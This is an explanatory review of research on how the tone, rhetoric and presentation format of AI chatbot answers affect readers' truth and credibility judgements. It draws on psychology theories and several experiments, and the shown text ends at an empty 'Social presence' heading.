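# How the Style of AI-Written Text Affects Whether People Believe It

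## How do people decide whether a statement is true?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions in fluent prose, and most readers have no quick way to check the answers. Researchers have begun to test how much the style of an AI answer affects whether readers believe it. Style means how a text expresses its content, including its tone, confidence, formality and format. Most of the theory behind these tests is older than chatbots and comes from experiments in which psychologists asked people about trivia, proverbs, faces and news headlines.

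Suppose that someone asks a chatbot whether Venus takes longer to turn once on its axis than to go round the Sun. It does, and a model could put the answer in at least three ways:

- Plain: "Yes. Venus takes about 243 Earth days to turn once on its axis and about 225 to orbit the Sun."
- Persuasive: "Yes, without question. Astronomers have measured it: Venus takes about 243 Earth days to turn once on its axis and only about 225 to orbit the Sun. The numbers settle the matter."
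- Casual: "yep, weird planet lol. takes about 243 Earth days to spin round once and like 225 to get round the Sun"

All three answers give the same two figures and conclusion. The persuasive answer adds a show of certainty and an appeal to the authority of astronomers. The casual answer drops the capital letters and adds slang. Yoo, Kang and Oh tested both kinds of rewriting on AI answers. An experimenter can make all three answers false just by swapping the figures and changing "yes" to "no".

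Even in this simple example, the separation is imperfect. "Astronomers have measured it" is itself a small claim, and a sensible reader might count it as evidence. Anyone who runs such an experiment has to decide how much evidence of this kind to allow.

### Belief as the starting point

A reader who has never thought about how Venus rotates will probably believe whichever answer they read. Levine (2014), in *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)*, built a theory of deception on this tendency. People presume that others are honest and do not consider that a message might be a lie until something makes them suspicious. Levine considers this habit good on the whole, because conversation could hardly work without it and most people tell the truth most of the time, though it does let the occasional liar deceive them.

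The habit is also hard to break. In an experiment that Levine and Steven McCornack published in 1990, participants still leaned towards belief after being made suspicious. Levine also doubts that people can detect lies from a speaker's manner, because manner is often misleading. In most experiments, people detect lies only slightly better than chance. Style is the closest thing to manner in a written answer, so readers who judge an answer by its style may also be misled.

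Levine and Street's *Lie–truth judgments* describes a rival theory, the adaptive lie detector account, in which people weigh whatever information they have in a roughly Bayesian way and lean towards "true" or "false" accordingly. The two theories predict much of the same behaviour but explain it differently. Both concern human honesty, but a language model that makes a false statement about Venus is not necessarily lying, and only experiments can show whether readers extend to a machine the good faith they extend to a person.

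Levine drew partly on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who traced belief back to the act of understanding. *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) contrasts two philosophers' accounts of belief. Descartes thought that the mind first holds an idea neutrally and then accepts or rejects it. Spinoza thought that understanding an idea already means accepting it, and that rejecting it takes a further step. Gilbert and colleagues compared the mind, as Spinoza saw it, to a library that tags its fiction but not its non-fiction. This system saves labour, but readers would take a new novel for fact until a librarian had read and tagged it.

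Given enough time, both kinds of mind reach the same verdict. An interruption should make them differ, because Spinoza's reader will be left with the initial acceptance. To test this, the experimenters showed 35 students statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor", which supposedly translated words of the Hopi language. On most trials, the word "true" or "false" then appeared on the screen. In some of those trials, a tone sounded three quarters of a second later, and the student had to press a button at once. In a later test, the interruption made no real difference to how often students correctly identified true statements (55% without it and 58% with it), but it reduced the figure for false statements from 55% to 35%.

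A second experiment used smiling faces, which the experimenters described as showing either real or feigned happiness. Participants correctly identified 65% of the feigned smiles when they were not interrupted, but only 35% when they were. Interruption had this effect even when participants learned that a smile was feigned before they saw it. In a third experiment, people who had only speed-read a false sentence about an imaginary animal, the "glark", became more likely to call the sentence true when they saw it again about ten seconds later.

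The strong reading of these famous results, that understanding a statement compels belief in it, is now in doubt. The samples were small (20 students saw the faces). Forcing people to choose between "true" and "false" also exaggerates their readiness to believe. When they can say that they are undecided, many do, much as Descartes would have expected. Nadarevic and Erdfelder reported in 2019 that mental load weakens memory for "true" verdicts as well as "false" ones, which Spinoza's account does not predict. The Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what’s true or false?* offers a more modest interpretation, in which people mark a statement as true or false when doing so will be useful to them. Someone learning a language gains little from remembering that a translation was wrong, whereas in a quiz both verdicts are worth remembering. Gilbert's weaker point, that doubting a statement can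 take attention that a distracted reader lacks, is easier to defend than the strong reading.

### Ease of reading and the effect of repetition

The usual explanation for why one wording seems truer than another is processing fluency, the felt ease of reading or understanding something, which readers tend to take as a sign of truth. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists several things that affect fluency, including the contrast between text and background, the legibility of fonts and handwriting, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) adds simpler words. Some of these factors are attractive to experimenters because they have nothing to do with meaning, so a sentence can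 be made easier to read without changing its words.

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, used colour to vary how easy statements were to read. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white background and asked whether each was true. Some statements were in blue or red, which stand out against white, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. Participants judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as expected by chance, and the easier ones significantly more often than chance. The difference was small, around 0.13 standard deviations.

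The effect of easy-to-read text on belief may be smaller than earlier studies suggested. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online experiments with statements in high-contrast and low-contrast colours. People read the high-contrast statements faster but were no more likely to judge them true. A sudden switch from hard to easy text made no difference either, although an influential 2008 experiment had found that it did. After pooling their data with the published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the colour effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought. This makes fluency a less certain explanation for why people believe well-written AI prose, because the colour effect was the cleanest demonstration of fluency.

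Rhyme, which a writer can control, can make a statement seem more accurate. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000), in *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)*, asked people how accurately aphorisms describe human behaviour, which is a measure of credibility. According to *If It Talks Like the Truth* in The American Scholar, the two researchers collected 30 rhyming aphorisms unfamiliar to both them and their participants, then removed the rhyme from each by replacing the last word with a synonym. Participants rated "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" as more accurate than the same sentence ending in "unmasks". The difference shrank when the researchers cautioned people to separate a saying's poetry from its meaning.

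Ease may not explain this result. In an earlier experiment, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) found that people understood the rhyming and non-rhyming versions equally well but still rated the rhyming ones as more accurate. Rhyme may make a sentence easier to process in a way that comprehension ratings don't measure, or readers may treat a pleasing sentence as a wise one. If the second explanation is right, the effect would also apply to graceful prose that isn't especially simple.

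The best-supported finding is that repetition makes people more likely to believe a statement, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *That’s just like, your opinion, man* describes a 1970s study in which Hasher and colleagues asked participants to rate the validity of true and false statements in three sessions, each two weeks apart. The later sessions mixed repeated statements with new ones, and participants rated the repeated statements as more valid, including the false ones. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they estimated an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44).

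In their comparisons, the effect of repetition was no weaker when the second statement kept only the gist of the first rather than its exact wording. The effect was smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for ordinary trivia statements (0.41). It was also much smaller when people had to judge whether each statement was true on first reading it (0.10) than when they simply read it (0.47). When the first version included a phrase such as "it is unlikely that", repeated statements seemed less true than new ones, though this result is based on only seven effect sizes.

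Ye and colleagues discuss two explanations for why repeated statements seem truer. According to the fluency account, a repeated statement is easier to process, and the reader mistakes this ease for truth. According to the referential account, the first reading links the statement's concepts in memory, and a statement whose concepts are coherently linked seems truer. If the referential account is right, part of the effect attributed to easy reading actually comes from familiar, coherent ideas, and polishing the prose would increase belief less than repetition does.

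### Two routes to persuasion

How much readers rely on such signals should depend on how hard they are thinking. The elaboration likelihood model, developed by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, describes two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people examine the arguments and evidence. On the peripheral route, they rely on cues that need little thought, such as an expert's title or a professional layout. People take the central route when they have both the motive and the ability to think a message through. Otherwise, they tend towards the peripheral route.

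*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) applies the model to people who look up medical questions. Someone with a worrying symptom has a strong motive to think carefully, but may lack the knowledge to assess a chatbot's answer, and anxiety uses up attention. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero expect such a person to rely on peripheral cues, including the chatbot's fluent language, correct grammar and clear structure, which can make an answer seem more credible whether or not it is accurate.

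This division is less clear for wording than for a photograph of a doctor. A hurried reader may take "Astronomers have measured it" as a sign of authority, while a careful reader may take it as a reason, though a weak one because it names no measurement. So an experiment that finds rhetorical wording raises belief doesn't show that readers weren't thinking. A better test is to give some readers more time, more knowledge or a stronger motive to think carefully, and see whether the effect of style shrinks. Petty and Cacioppo were also writing about attitudes, such as whether a policy is good, which differ somewhat from judgements about facts such as the rotation of Venus.

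### How to measure an effect of style

Discernment is how well a reader tells true statements from false ones. Response bias is a reader's general tendency to answer "true" or "false", whatever the statement. Suppose that readers believe 60% of false statements written in a persuasive style and 30% of those written in a plain one. The persuasive style might have reduced discernment, or it might have made readers more likely to answer "true" to any statement. To separate the two effects, an experimenter must show readers both true and false statements in each style and calculate both discernment and response bias.

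Signal detection theory, a set of methods that psychologists took over from work on radar, supplies a formula for each. Let H be the share of true statements that readers call true, and F the share of false statements that they call true. Then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1, and about 16% becomes −1. Discernment, d', is zero when readers accept true and false statements equally often, and increases as they get better at telling them apart. Response bias, c, is negative when readers lean towards answering "true" and positive when they lean towards "false".

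Suppose an experiment compares the three styles, and readers accept 80% of true answers and 30% of false ones in the plain style. Since z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.30) is −0.524, d' is 0.842 + 0.524, or about 1.37, and c is −(0.842 − 0.524)/2, or about −0.16.

| Style | True answers called true (H) | False answers called true (F) | Discernment (d') | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
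| Persuasive | 85% | 60% | 0.78 | −0.64 |
| Casual | 60% | 15% | 1.29 | +0.39 |

Persuasive wording greatly reduces discernment here and makes readers more inclined to judge an answer true. They accept slightly more of the true answers and twice as many of the false ones. Casual wording barely changes discernment. It mainly makes readers more doubtful, so they reject more answers, both true and false.

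An experiment needs both true and false answers to avoid misleading results. Testing only false answers would make casual wording look like a solution, because it halves the share of them that readers believe. Persuasive wording would look like a small improvement if the experiment tested only true answers. AI researchers call it overreliance when people accept a wrong AI answer, and underreliance when they reject a correct one.

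Which failure causes more wrong judgements depends on how often the AI is right. If half the answers are true, readers in the invented experiment judge 75% of plain answers correctly, 72.5% of casual ones and 62.5% of persuasive ones. If nine in ten are true, they judge 80.5% of persuasive answers correctly, 79% of plain ones and 62.5% of casual ones. Readers of the persuasive style then do best simply because saying "true" is usually right, although they still believe 60% of the false answers. The percentage of correct judgements is therefore not a substitute for d'.

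### Doubt about true news

In the invented experiment, readers of the plain style lean slightly towards belief, as Levine's theory would suggest. With news, people seem to lean slightly towards disbelief. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 articles in which 194,438 participants from 40 countries rated the accuracy of real news items, some true and some that fact-checkers had found false. People told the two apart well, rating true news as more accurate by 1.12 standard deviations on average. They erred more by doubting true news than by believing false news, but this bias was small, at 0.32 standard deviations.

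Pfänder and Altay mostly had only average ratings, so they could not compute c for every study. Instead they measured how far ratings of true news fell short of a perfect score and subtracted the corresponding error for false news. The same calculation on the invented figures gives −10 points for the plain style, −45 for the persuasive and +25 for the casual, which are the same signs as c. Where they had individual answers, they also used d' and c and reached the same conclusions. In those data, about 80% of participants showed some discernment, and 59% were more sceptical than credulous.

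Pfänder and Altay give reasons why news could be an exception to truth-default theory. Trust in journalists is low in much of the world, and many of the experiments presented headlines as social media posts, which people trust less. Readers were more sceptical of headlines with a picture than of text alone, but they were no better at telling true from false in either format. They were also much more sceptical of news that went against their party, with no measurable change in how well they told true from false. Both results resemble the invented experiment, in which the casual style raises doubt about true and false statements alike.

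This scepticism didn't appear with every set of headlines, though. Most of the false items came from fact-checking websites, which may pick out claims that are easy to doubt. Three of the articles instead collected headlines automatically as outlets published them, and their 10,170 American participants showed lower discernment and erred on the side of belief. Pfänder and Altay also left out experiments in which researchers had invented the false items or altered the true ones, so their averages describe reactions to ordinary headlines, not the effect of rewording them. We therefore can't assume in advance whether readers will lean towards believing or doubting AI answers.

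### Why belief has no single measure

Pfänder and Altay calculated those averages by treating ratings of accuracy, credibility, trustworthiness and reliability as one outcome. This is defensible for studying whether people can tell true news from false at all, but riskier for studying the effects of style, because a change of style could affect one of these ratings and not another.

In a truth judgement, a reader decides whether a statement is true, and a researcher can check that decision against the facts. A credibility rating covers more than truth. Anderl and colleagues asked participants how accurate, trustworthy and believable each text was, and a reader who accepts both figures in a slangy answer about Venus could still rate it less trustworthy because of the slang. Agreement differs from both because people can agree with an opinion, such as that cities should ban cars. Opinions have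 no correct answer to score against, so researchers cannot calculate H, F or discernment for them.

Researchers measure attitude change by comparing a person's view before and after reading. *The Psychology of Falsehood* (Nandi, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2025) uses an old distinction between reversing a verdict and becoming surer of it. Reversals are harder to bring about. An average shift of five points on a scale could come from a few people who changed sides or from many who moved a little further in the direction they already favoured. Only the people who changed sides would answer a true-or-false question differently.

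Trust usually attaches to a source, so a person may distrust chatbots in general and still believe a particular answer from one. Anderl and colleagues asked about trust separately, after the participants had rated all the texts, and Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero also distinguish the credibility of a message from that of the medium that carries it. A trusting character does not seem to make people call more statements true. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* (2025) found no evidence of such a link.

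Two experiments that ask the same question can get different results because they offer different answer options. In the news studies that Pfänder and Altay combined, discernment (how much more accurate people rated true news than false news) averaged 1.28 standard deviations on four-point scales and about 0.37 less when people could answer only yes or no.

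## What happens when an AI answer is made more rhetorical or more casual?

Yoo, Kang and Oh (2025), in *Deciphering Deception*, varied the wording of AI answers and studied users' truth judgements. They compared three levels of rhetorical presence, meaning the amount of persuasive wording in an answer. They also compared four rhetorical elements, which are persuasive features such as an appeal to emotion or to the speaker's authority, and interviewed users about how they tell true statements from false ones. The study's abstract reports the direction of the findings but not their size, and it doesn't include a sample size, percentages, example answers or the names of the four elements.

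### Four findings on rhetoric and tone

Users found it hard to tell true answers from false ones when the answers contained few rhetorical elements. If the question is whether a day on Venus is longer than its year, the answer "Yes, 243 days against 225" gives a reader almost nothing to judge except the claim itself, and someone who knows nothing about Venus can only guess whether it is true. Removing persuasive wording may therefore not be enough to help people judge AI answers better.

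Answers with more rhetoric often misled users into accepting false statements. The rhetoric may have made users more inclined to judge any statement true, worse at telling true from false, or both. The abstract doesn't report how the same wording affected true statements, so the cause is unclear. Rhetoric could even have improved discernment while leading users to accept more false statements. For example, suppose readers accept 55% of true and 45% of false answers when the style is sparse, but 85% of true and 60% of false answers when it is rhetorical. Their d', a measure of discernment, would rise from 0.25 to 0.78.

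Raffini, Macori and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive Could LLMs Be?*, summarise the study a little differently, saying that text rich in rhetoric often seems more credible even when it is wrong, and that text without rhetoric can seem less reliable because its structure is weaker. But readers can find an answer hard to classify without finding it unreliable. Readers who guess at random still accept about half of what they read, whereas those who find a text unreliable accept less.

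Users often judged casual, human-like answers to be false. The abstract treats "casual" and "human-like" as one quality, but a chatbot can write "I" and describe its feelings in formal prose, or write "like 225" without showing any personality. Warmth is a separate quality, which other experiments have tested. If users doubted true and false answers alike, they would catch some errors but also rely too little on correct answers.

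Finally, users preferred technical, precise answers. Yoo and colleagues report that users' expectations of AI influenced their truth judgements, and that answers meeting those expectations seemed more truthful. A user who expects AI to be technical and precise would then find such an answer easier to believe. The preference alone doesn't show this, because people can also prefer an answer that is more useful or quicker to check.

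### Answers that break expectations

Yoo and colleagues draw on language expectancy theory, a theory of persuasion that the communication researcher Michael Burgoon and others developed in the 1970s. It mainly concerns attitude change. According to AURA Lab's *Language Expectancy Theory*, people learn from their culture how a given kind of speaker ought to phrase an appeal, and they judge the speaker's wording by those expectations. A message persuades if it meets these expectations or departs from them in a welcome way. An unwelcome departure provokes resistance.

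In experiments that varied both a speaker's credibility and the intensity of their language, intense language made highly credible speakers more persuasive than restrained language did, but it made less credible speakers less persuasive. For example, a respected doctor can persuade more people by urging vaccination in vivid, forceful language, while the same script from an unknown influencer tends to seem pushy.

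A reader who expects a chatbot to write like an encyclopaedia would be put off by "yep, weird planet lol" and would resist the claim that came with it. The same words might be just as believable as formal ones if they came from a friend who studies astronomy, because friends write like that. On this account, casual wording raises doubt only when it doesn't match what readers expect from the speaker.

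The theory could also explain why rhetorical answers mislead people. Readers who regard a chatbot as an authority would accept forceful language from it, as they do from a doctor. Readers who distrust AI should then react badly to phrases like "Yes, without question". A researcher could test this by first measuring readers' trust in AI, then checking whether rhetoric makes answers more convincing to those who trust it and less convincing to those who don't.

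Researchers can't easily predict, though, which departures readers will welcome. A chatbot's joke might please one person and irritate another, and AURA Lab notes that the theory gives little guidance on where a welcome surprise becomes an unwelcome one. If researchers call casual wording a negative violation only after seeing belief fall, the label doesn't explain the fall. To avoid this circularity, they need to record what people expect before showing them any answers.

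### Readers with few clues

Yoo and colleagues also draw on the adaptive lie detector account (ALIED), the rival to Levine's truth-default theory. In *ALIED*, Street (2015) divides the information people use into two kinds. Individuating information is about the particular statement, such as a confession that it is false or the amount of detail in it. Context-general information applies across many statements, such as the belief that most people are honest or that salespeople often lie. People rely more on context-general information when the individuating information is weak.

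Street therefore regards the tendency to believe others as an informed guess, made because most speakers are honest. Police officers, who expect many of the people they question to lie, tend instead to guess that a speaker is lying. Guessing would also explain why people are less inclined to believe a speaker when they are allowed to answer "unsure".

The trade-off also appears in the laboratory. Participants learned how often each of four behavioural cues accompanied true statements, from 20% to 80% of the time. They then heard either that most speakers would lie or that most would tell the truth. When the cues were uninformative, participants leaned towards what they had heard about the speakers. When the cues were more informative, what they had heard had little or no effect.

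A casual tone could reduce belief in two ways. Readers may infer from slang that the facts in that particular answer were also handled carelessly. Slang may also make them think of the source as a stranger on a forum rather than a reference work, and so as less reliable in general. Both effects should be strongest among people who know little about the subject.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a reader thinks 80% of a chatbot's answers are true, which is odds of 4 to 1, and that slang is four times as common in its false answers as in its true ones. A slangy answer lowers the odds to 1 to 1, so the reader's belief falls from 80% to 50%. A better-informed reader also remembers figures for Venus that match the answer, and considers such a match 20 times as likely if the answer is true as if it is false. This reader's belief is about 99% for a plain answer and 95% for a slangy one. The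 slang lowers belief by 30 percentage points for the first reader and by fewer than 4 for the second.

ALIED also fits the finding that sparse answers are hard to classify, since they offer few individuating clues. Rhetorical answers seem to offer more, but Street predicts that people will judge badly when they overestimate how informative a clue is, which could easily happen with AI text. Detail has some value as a sign of honesty in human speech, but a language model can add detail to a false answer as easily as to a true one.

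However, reliable information does not always stop people from being misled by weaker clues. Street describes an experiment by Charles Bond and colleagues in which participants knew a speaker's incentives, and these showed for certain whether the speaker was lying. Participants were nearly perfect at judging this from the incentives alone, but their accuracy fell to just under 80% when they could also observe the speaker's behaviour. Similarly, a reader who knows the facts about Venus might still be put off by "lol". Street acknowledges that ALIED does not explain how people combine several individuating clues. Peebles and Street (2024) also point out, in *Combining individuating and context-general cues in lie detection*, that no account of lie–truth judgements had explained how memory produces the verdict.

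Language expectancy theory and ALIED both explain why readers doubt casual answers, so the finding does not show which theory is right. Telling readers that a chatbot always writes casually would not settle the question either. Both theories imply that the doubt should then fade, because slang would no longer violate readers' expectations or help them judge whether a particular answer was wrong. Comparing experts with novices would be more informative. ALIED implies that casual wording should reduce belief less among experts, whereas language expectancy theory gives no reason to expect that knowing astronomy would make slang from a chatbot more acceptable.

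### Whether tone caused the doubt

It is difficult to make an answer more rhetorical without adding content. For example, "Astronomers have measured it" adds a factual claim. The choice and order of facts can also persuade. Raffini and colleagues analysed 62 argumentative essays that students had obtained from ChatGPT in April 2025. One essay on robot carers for the elderly began with World Health Organization figures on ageing and a shortage of carers, and then argued for the robots. Every sentence before the thesis sounded neutral and factual, but ChatGPT had selected the facts to suit the conclusion.

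The researchers also measured how the students' attitudes changed. The students often accepted the benefits that ChatGPT described, but their ethical concerns tended to persist or grow. The study had no plainer version of the essays for comparison, so it doesn't show what effect, if any, the rhetoric had. The result does suggest that a well-organised argument from an AI has limited influence on opinions about ethical questions.

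Making an answer more casual can also change its content, because people round numbers and leave things out when they write casually. If the casual answers in Yoo and colleagues' study were vaguer than the technical ones, users may have doubted them for a good reason. The finding that users preferred "technical, precise" answers likewise combines style with content.

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) addresses this problem for confident wording. The researchers generated an answer in a neutral tone, then made a more detailed version by giving the model extra facts. Separately, they added hedges such as "I'm not sure" or definite phrases such as "Undoubtedly". Two levels of detail and three of confidence gave six answers to each factual claim, so the researchers could compare the effects of detail and confidence.

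A similar experiment on casual wording would need four answers about Venus:

| | Formal | Casual |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | Venus rotates once in about 243 Earth days and orbits the Sun in about 225. | yep, about 243 Earth days to spin once and about 225 to get round the Sun lol |
| Vague | Venus takes somewhat longer to rotate once than to orbit the Sun. | yep, takes a bit longer to spin once than to get round the Sun lol |

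A study could separate the effects of tone and missing information by testing a casual and a non-casual answer, each in a vague and a detailed version. If readers doubted the two casual answers equally, tone would be responsible. If they doubted the two vague answers instead, missing information would be. Each answer would also need a false version.

Interviews can suggest explanations but are weak evidence of causes. Street gives an example from research on lying: people say they watch for poor clues such as eye contact, but analyses of their actual judgements show that they rely on more informative ones. So a user who says "it sounded too chatty for an AI" may be sincere but wrong about what influenced their judgement.

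People's explanations can also contradict each other. *Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed*, by Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, reports six experiments in which 4,600 participants tried to identify AI-written self-descriptions, such as those on dating and professional profiles. When explaining their guesses, some participants took grammatical errors as a sign of a poor AI, while others took them as a sign of a fallible human. Participants were judging who wrote the text, not whether it was true. To show that expectations cause doubt, researchers would have to assign them at random, for instance by telling only half the participants that a chatbot writes casually.

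### Formal and casual wording in other studies

Other evidence on tone is mixed, and most of it concerns preference or trust. *HumT DumT* (2025) supports the finding that people prefer AI answers that sound less human. It scored the human-likeness of responses in several large datasets in which people had chosen between AI responses. The preferred responses were 4% less human-like on average, and they were less human-like in every topic. Greetings were an exception, with people preferring something like "Hi! How can I help you?" to "State your query." The difference is small, and with hundreds of thousands of samples even a trivial one would be statistically significant. The preferred answers may also have been better in other ways.

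In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), by contrast, some of the 99 participants commented at the end of the experiment on what affected their trust. Participants said that informal language made AI responses more trustworthy, and that metaphors and claims that the assistant had thought "long and deeply" made them less so. They gave a lack of explanation as a reason for both trust and distrust. However, their trust ratings did not differ significantly between the explanation styles tested.

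A formal tone can also reduce trust. *Fitting the Message to the Moment* (2025) describes a trial of AI-written messages that offered people help with stress based on events in their calendars. Participants found the messages too formal and too obviously written by a language model, which lowered their trust and made them less willing to share personal information. The researchers call the study an initial probe and suggest that future systems should match each user's tone. This result is compatible with the doubt that Yoo and colleagues found, because someone who wants comfort before a difficult meeting may expect a different tone from someone who asks about the rotation of Venus.

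Expectations also change over time. AURA Lab cautions that early experiments on language expectancy theory found that women who used very intense language were often less persuasive, a result that depended on the gender norms of the period. Yoo and colleagues' study appeared online in 2024, so its participants had formed their ideas of how an AI should write when chatbots were still new to most people. By late 2025, *Personality over Precision* (2025), which reports a survey of 173 people about their use of Google and ChatGPT, described users as trusting chat interfaces for their conversational flow and personality. People who have come to expect personality from a chatbot may find a casual answer less suspicious than Yoo and colleagues' participants did.

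## Does the chat format make false statements more believable?

The same answer about Venus can appear word for word on an encyclopaedia page or in a chat window, or be read aloud by a smart speaker. This makes format easier to test than tone, because researchers don't have to decide whether a reworded sentence still makes the same claim. Two research teams gave participants the same information in different formats and asked them to rate how credible it was, but not to judge whether it was true.

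### Four health claims in three formats

Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero took four claims from a fact-checking service and wrote a short text in Polish about each. The two true texts said that vitamin C supplements do not prevent infections and that soaking the feet in warm water can help reduce a fever, though the evidence for the footbath is weaker. One false text promoted urine therapy, and the other claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure need no medication.

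Each of the 405 participants was randomly assigned to see all four texts as online articles, conversations with ChatGPT or posts on a discussion forum. After each text they rated its credibility from 1 ("definitely not credible") to 5 ("definitely credible").

| Format | Participants | True texts | False texts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 141 | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.99 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 146 | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
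| Forum post | 118 | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

The gap between the average ratings of true and false texts is a rating-scale version of discernment, the ability to tell true from false. The researchers calculated this gap from unrounded averages. It was nearly 50% larger for the chat than for the forum, but almost twice as large for the article as for the chat.

Format affected credibility ratings only for the false texts. Participants rated these 0.38 points higher in a chat than in an article, and 0.66 points higher on a forum than in an article (p < .001 for both). Ratings of the true texts differed little between formats, and chance alone would produce differences at least that large about half the time (p = .514). Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero had also expected the chat format to raise credibility overall, but the difference between chat and article was not statistically significant when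 they averaged true and false texts together.

The format also changed which kind of error readers made. Pfänder and Altay's measure of bias, the error on true items minus the error on false ones, is 0.66 for the article (1.83 − 1.17), 0.35 for the chat and −0.03 for the forum. Article readers erred mainly by doubting true claims, as news readers do. This tendency was about half as strong in the chat and absent on the forum, but readers of those formats did not believe the true texts any more than article readers did.

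The false texts' average rating stayed below the midpoint of 3 in every format, so a typical forum reader was closer to undecided than convinced. "More believable" therefore does not mean that most people believed the false texts.

Among the 146 people who saw the chat format, those who used language models more often did not find the texts measurably more or less credible. The correlation was 0.01 overall and close to zero for true and false texts separately. A strong link would probably have shown up in a group of this size, but a weak one might not have.

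### What the forum result rules out

False claims were at least as believable in a stranger's forum post as they were coming from a chatbot, so the effect is not peculiar to AI and can't be explained by people thinking of machines as objective. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero suggest that an article encourages readers to examine the content, while a conversational format encourages them to judge by fluency and coherence. This explanation fits the two-route model of persuasion, but they did not measure how carefully anyone read.

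The three formats also differed in ways unrelated to conversation. The article had a photograph and sharing buttons, the forum post had voting buttons and a username that suggested health expertise, and the chat had no picture. Any of these details might have affected the ratings.

The photograph does not obviously explain the result, because if it made readers more sceptical in general, as pictures did with news headlines, it would also have lowered the ratings of true articles. The username is a more plausible reason why the forum scored higher than the chat. But if it made the writer seem like an expert, it should also have made the true texts more credible, and at 3.20 out of 5 their ratings had plenty of room to rise. Showing the article without its photograph and the forum post under a neutral name would test both explanations.

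The study also used only four topics, two of them false, so an odd reaction to one false text could account for much of the difference between formats. No topic appeared in both a true and a false version, so the gaps between ratings of true and false texts partly reflect the choice of claims. Participants found the false claims less familiar than the true ones, and less familiar claims tended to get lower ratings. That could widen the gap in all three formats, but it does not explain why the gap was widest for the article.

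The study may exaggerate the effect of format because the researchers excluded 49 people who could not correctly say afterwards which format they had seen. This is a sensible check on attention, but people who never noticed the format are presumably the ones it affected least. Most recruits were students, and 80% of the final sample were women.

### The same answers typed, spoken or on a page

Anderl and colleagues controlled for topic by writing an accurate and an inaccurate version of every answer. In two preregistered experiments, with plans published beforehand, 1,222 people in the UK rated answers to general questions such as how many people died on the Titanic and what appendicitis is. One group saw accurate answers on half of the topics and inaccurate answers on the rest, and a second group saw the reverse.

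The inaccurate answers contained two to four errors, some of which were contradictions that a reader could catch without knowing the subject. One answer correctly advised people who meet a wolf to make loud noises, but said this would keep the wolf from noticing them.

Participants saw a Wikipedia page, a screen recording of ChatGPT typing out its answer, or a video of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa speaking its answer. In every format, they rated accurate answers as more credible than inaccurate ones on average. The table compares how well they told accurate and inaccurate answers apart in each format.

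| Comparison of discernment | Experiment 1 (556 people) | Experiment 2 (666 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Voice and encyclopaedia | Lower for voice (p < .001) | Lower for voice (p = .008) |
| Chat and encyclopaedia | No significant difference (p = .212) | Lower for chat (p = .029) |
| Voice and chat | Lower for voice (p = .02) | No significant difference (p = .665) |

The evidence that voice reduces discernment relative to the encyclopaedia is solid, since it did so in both experiments. The evidence for typed chat is weaker, because only one of the two experiments found the effect, and the p-value was not especially low. A small but real effect would often produce results like these, and Anderl and colleagues had predicted the result before running the second experiment, which makes a fluke less likely.

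They also changed the materials between the experiments, dropping the wolf question and one about the number of bones in the human body. In the first experiment, people in the chat and voice groups had rated the inaccurate answer about bones slightly above the accurate one. Dropping the bones question should, if anything, have made the chat format look better, so the change of topics does not easily explain why the effect was statistically significant only in the second experiment.

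Brand names had no effect in the second experiment, where half of the participants saw the real brands and half saw a generic chatbot, voice assistant or encyclopaedia. The reputations of ChatGPT and Wikipedia in particular therefore don't explain the results. But readers may have expectations of encyclopaedias in general, and the unbranded version still looked like one.

Anderl and colleagues think that people spot errors more easily in writing than in speech, because they can reread a sentence, but less easily when the format is conversational. Typed chat is both written and conversational, so on this account its errors would be harder to spot than those in ordinary text but easier than those in spoken conversation.

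However, speech seems to make information more believable even when people can reread the text. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) tested a simulated language model on 2,165 people and found that they rated its information as more accurate when they heard it as well as read it. Having the system call itself "I" also raised accuracy ratings, but in only one of the contexts tested.

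### A null result with accurate texts

In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023) found no significant effect of format on ratings of competence, trustworthiness, clarity or engagement. They showed 606 people four short reference texts, on subjects such as Canada and the US Senate, laid out like ChatGPT, like Wikipedia or as plain text. The median trustworthiness rating was 4.25 out of 5 for all three layouts.

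Anderl and colleagues attribute this to Huschens and colleagues' use of still images, which make a chat seem less like a conversation than a recording of text being typed does. Another possible reason is that Huschens and colleagues had checked the AI-written texts and found no major errors, so their participants had almost nothing false to detect. The health experiment favours this second explanation. It also used still images and found no effect of format on true texts, but the chat format made false texts more credible.

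### Social presence

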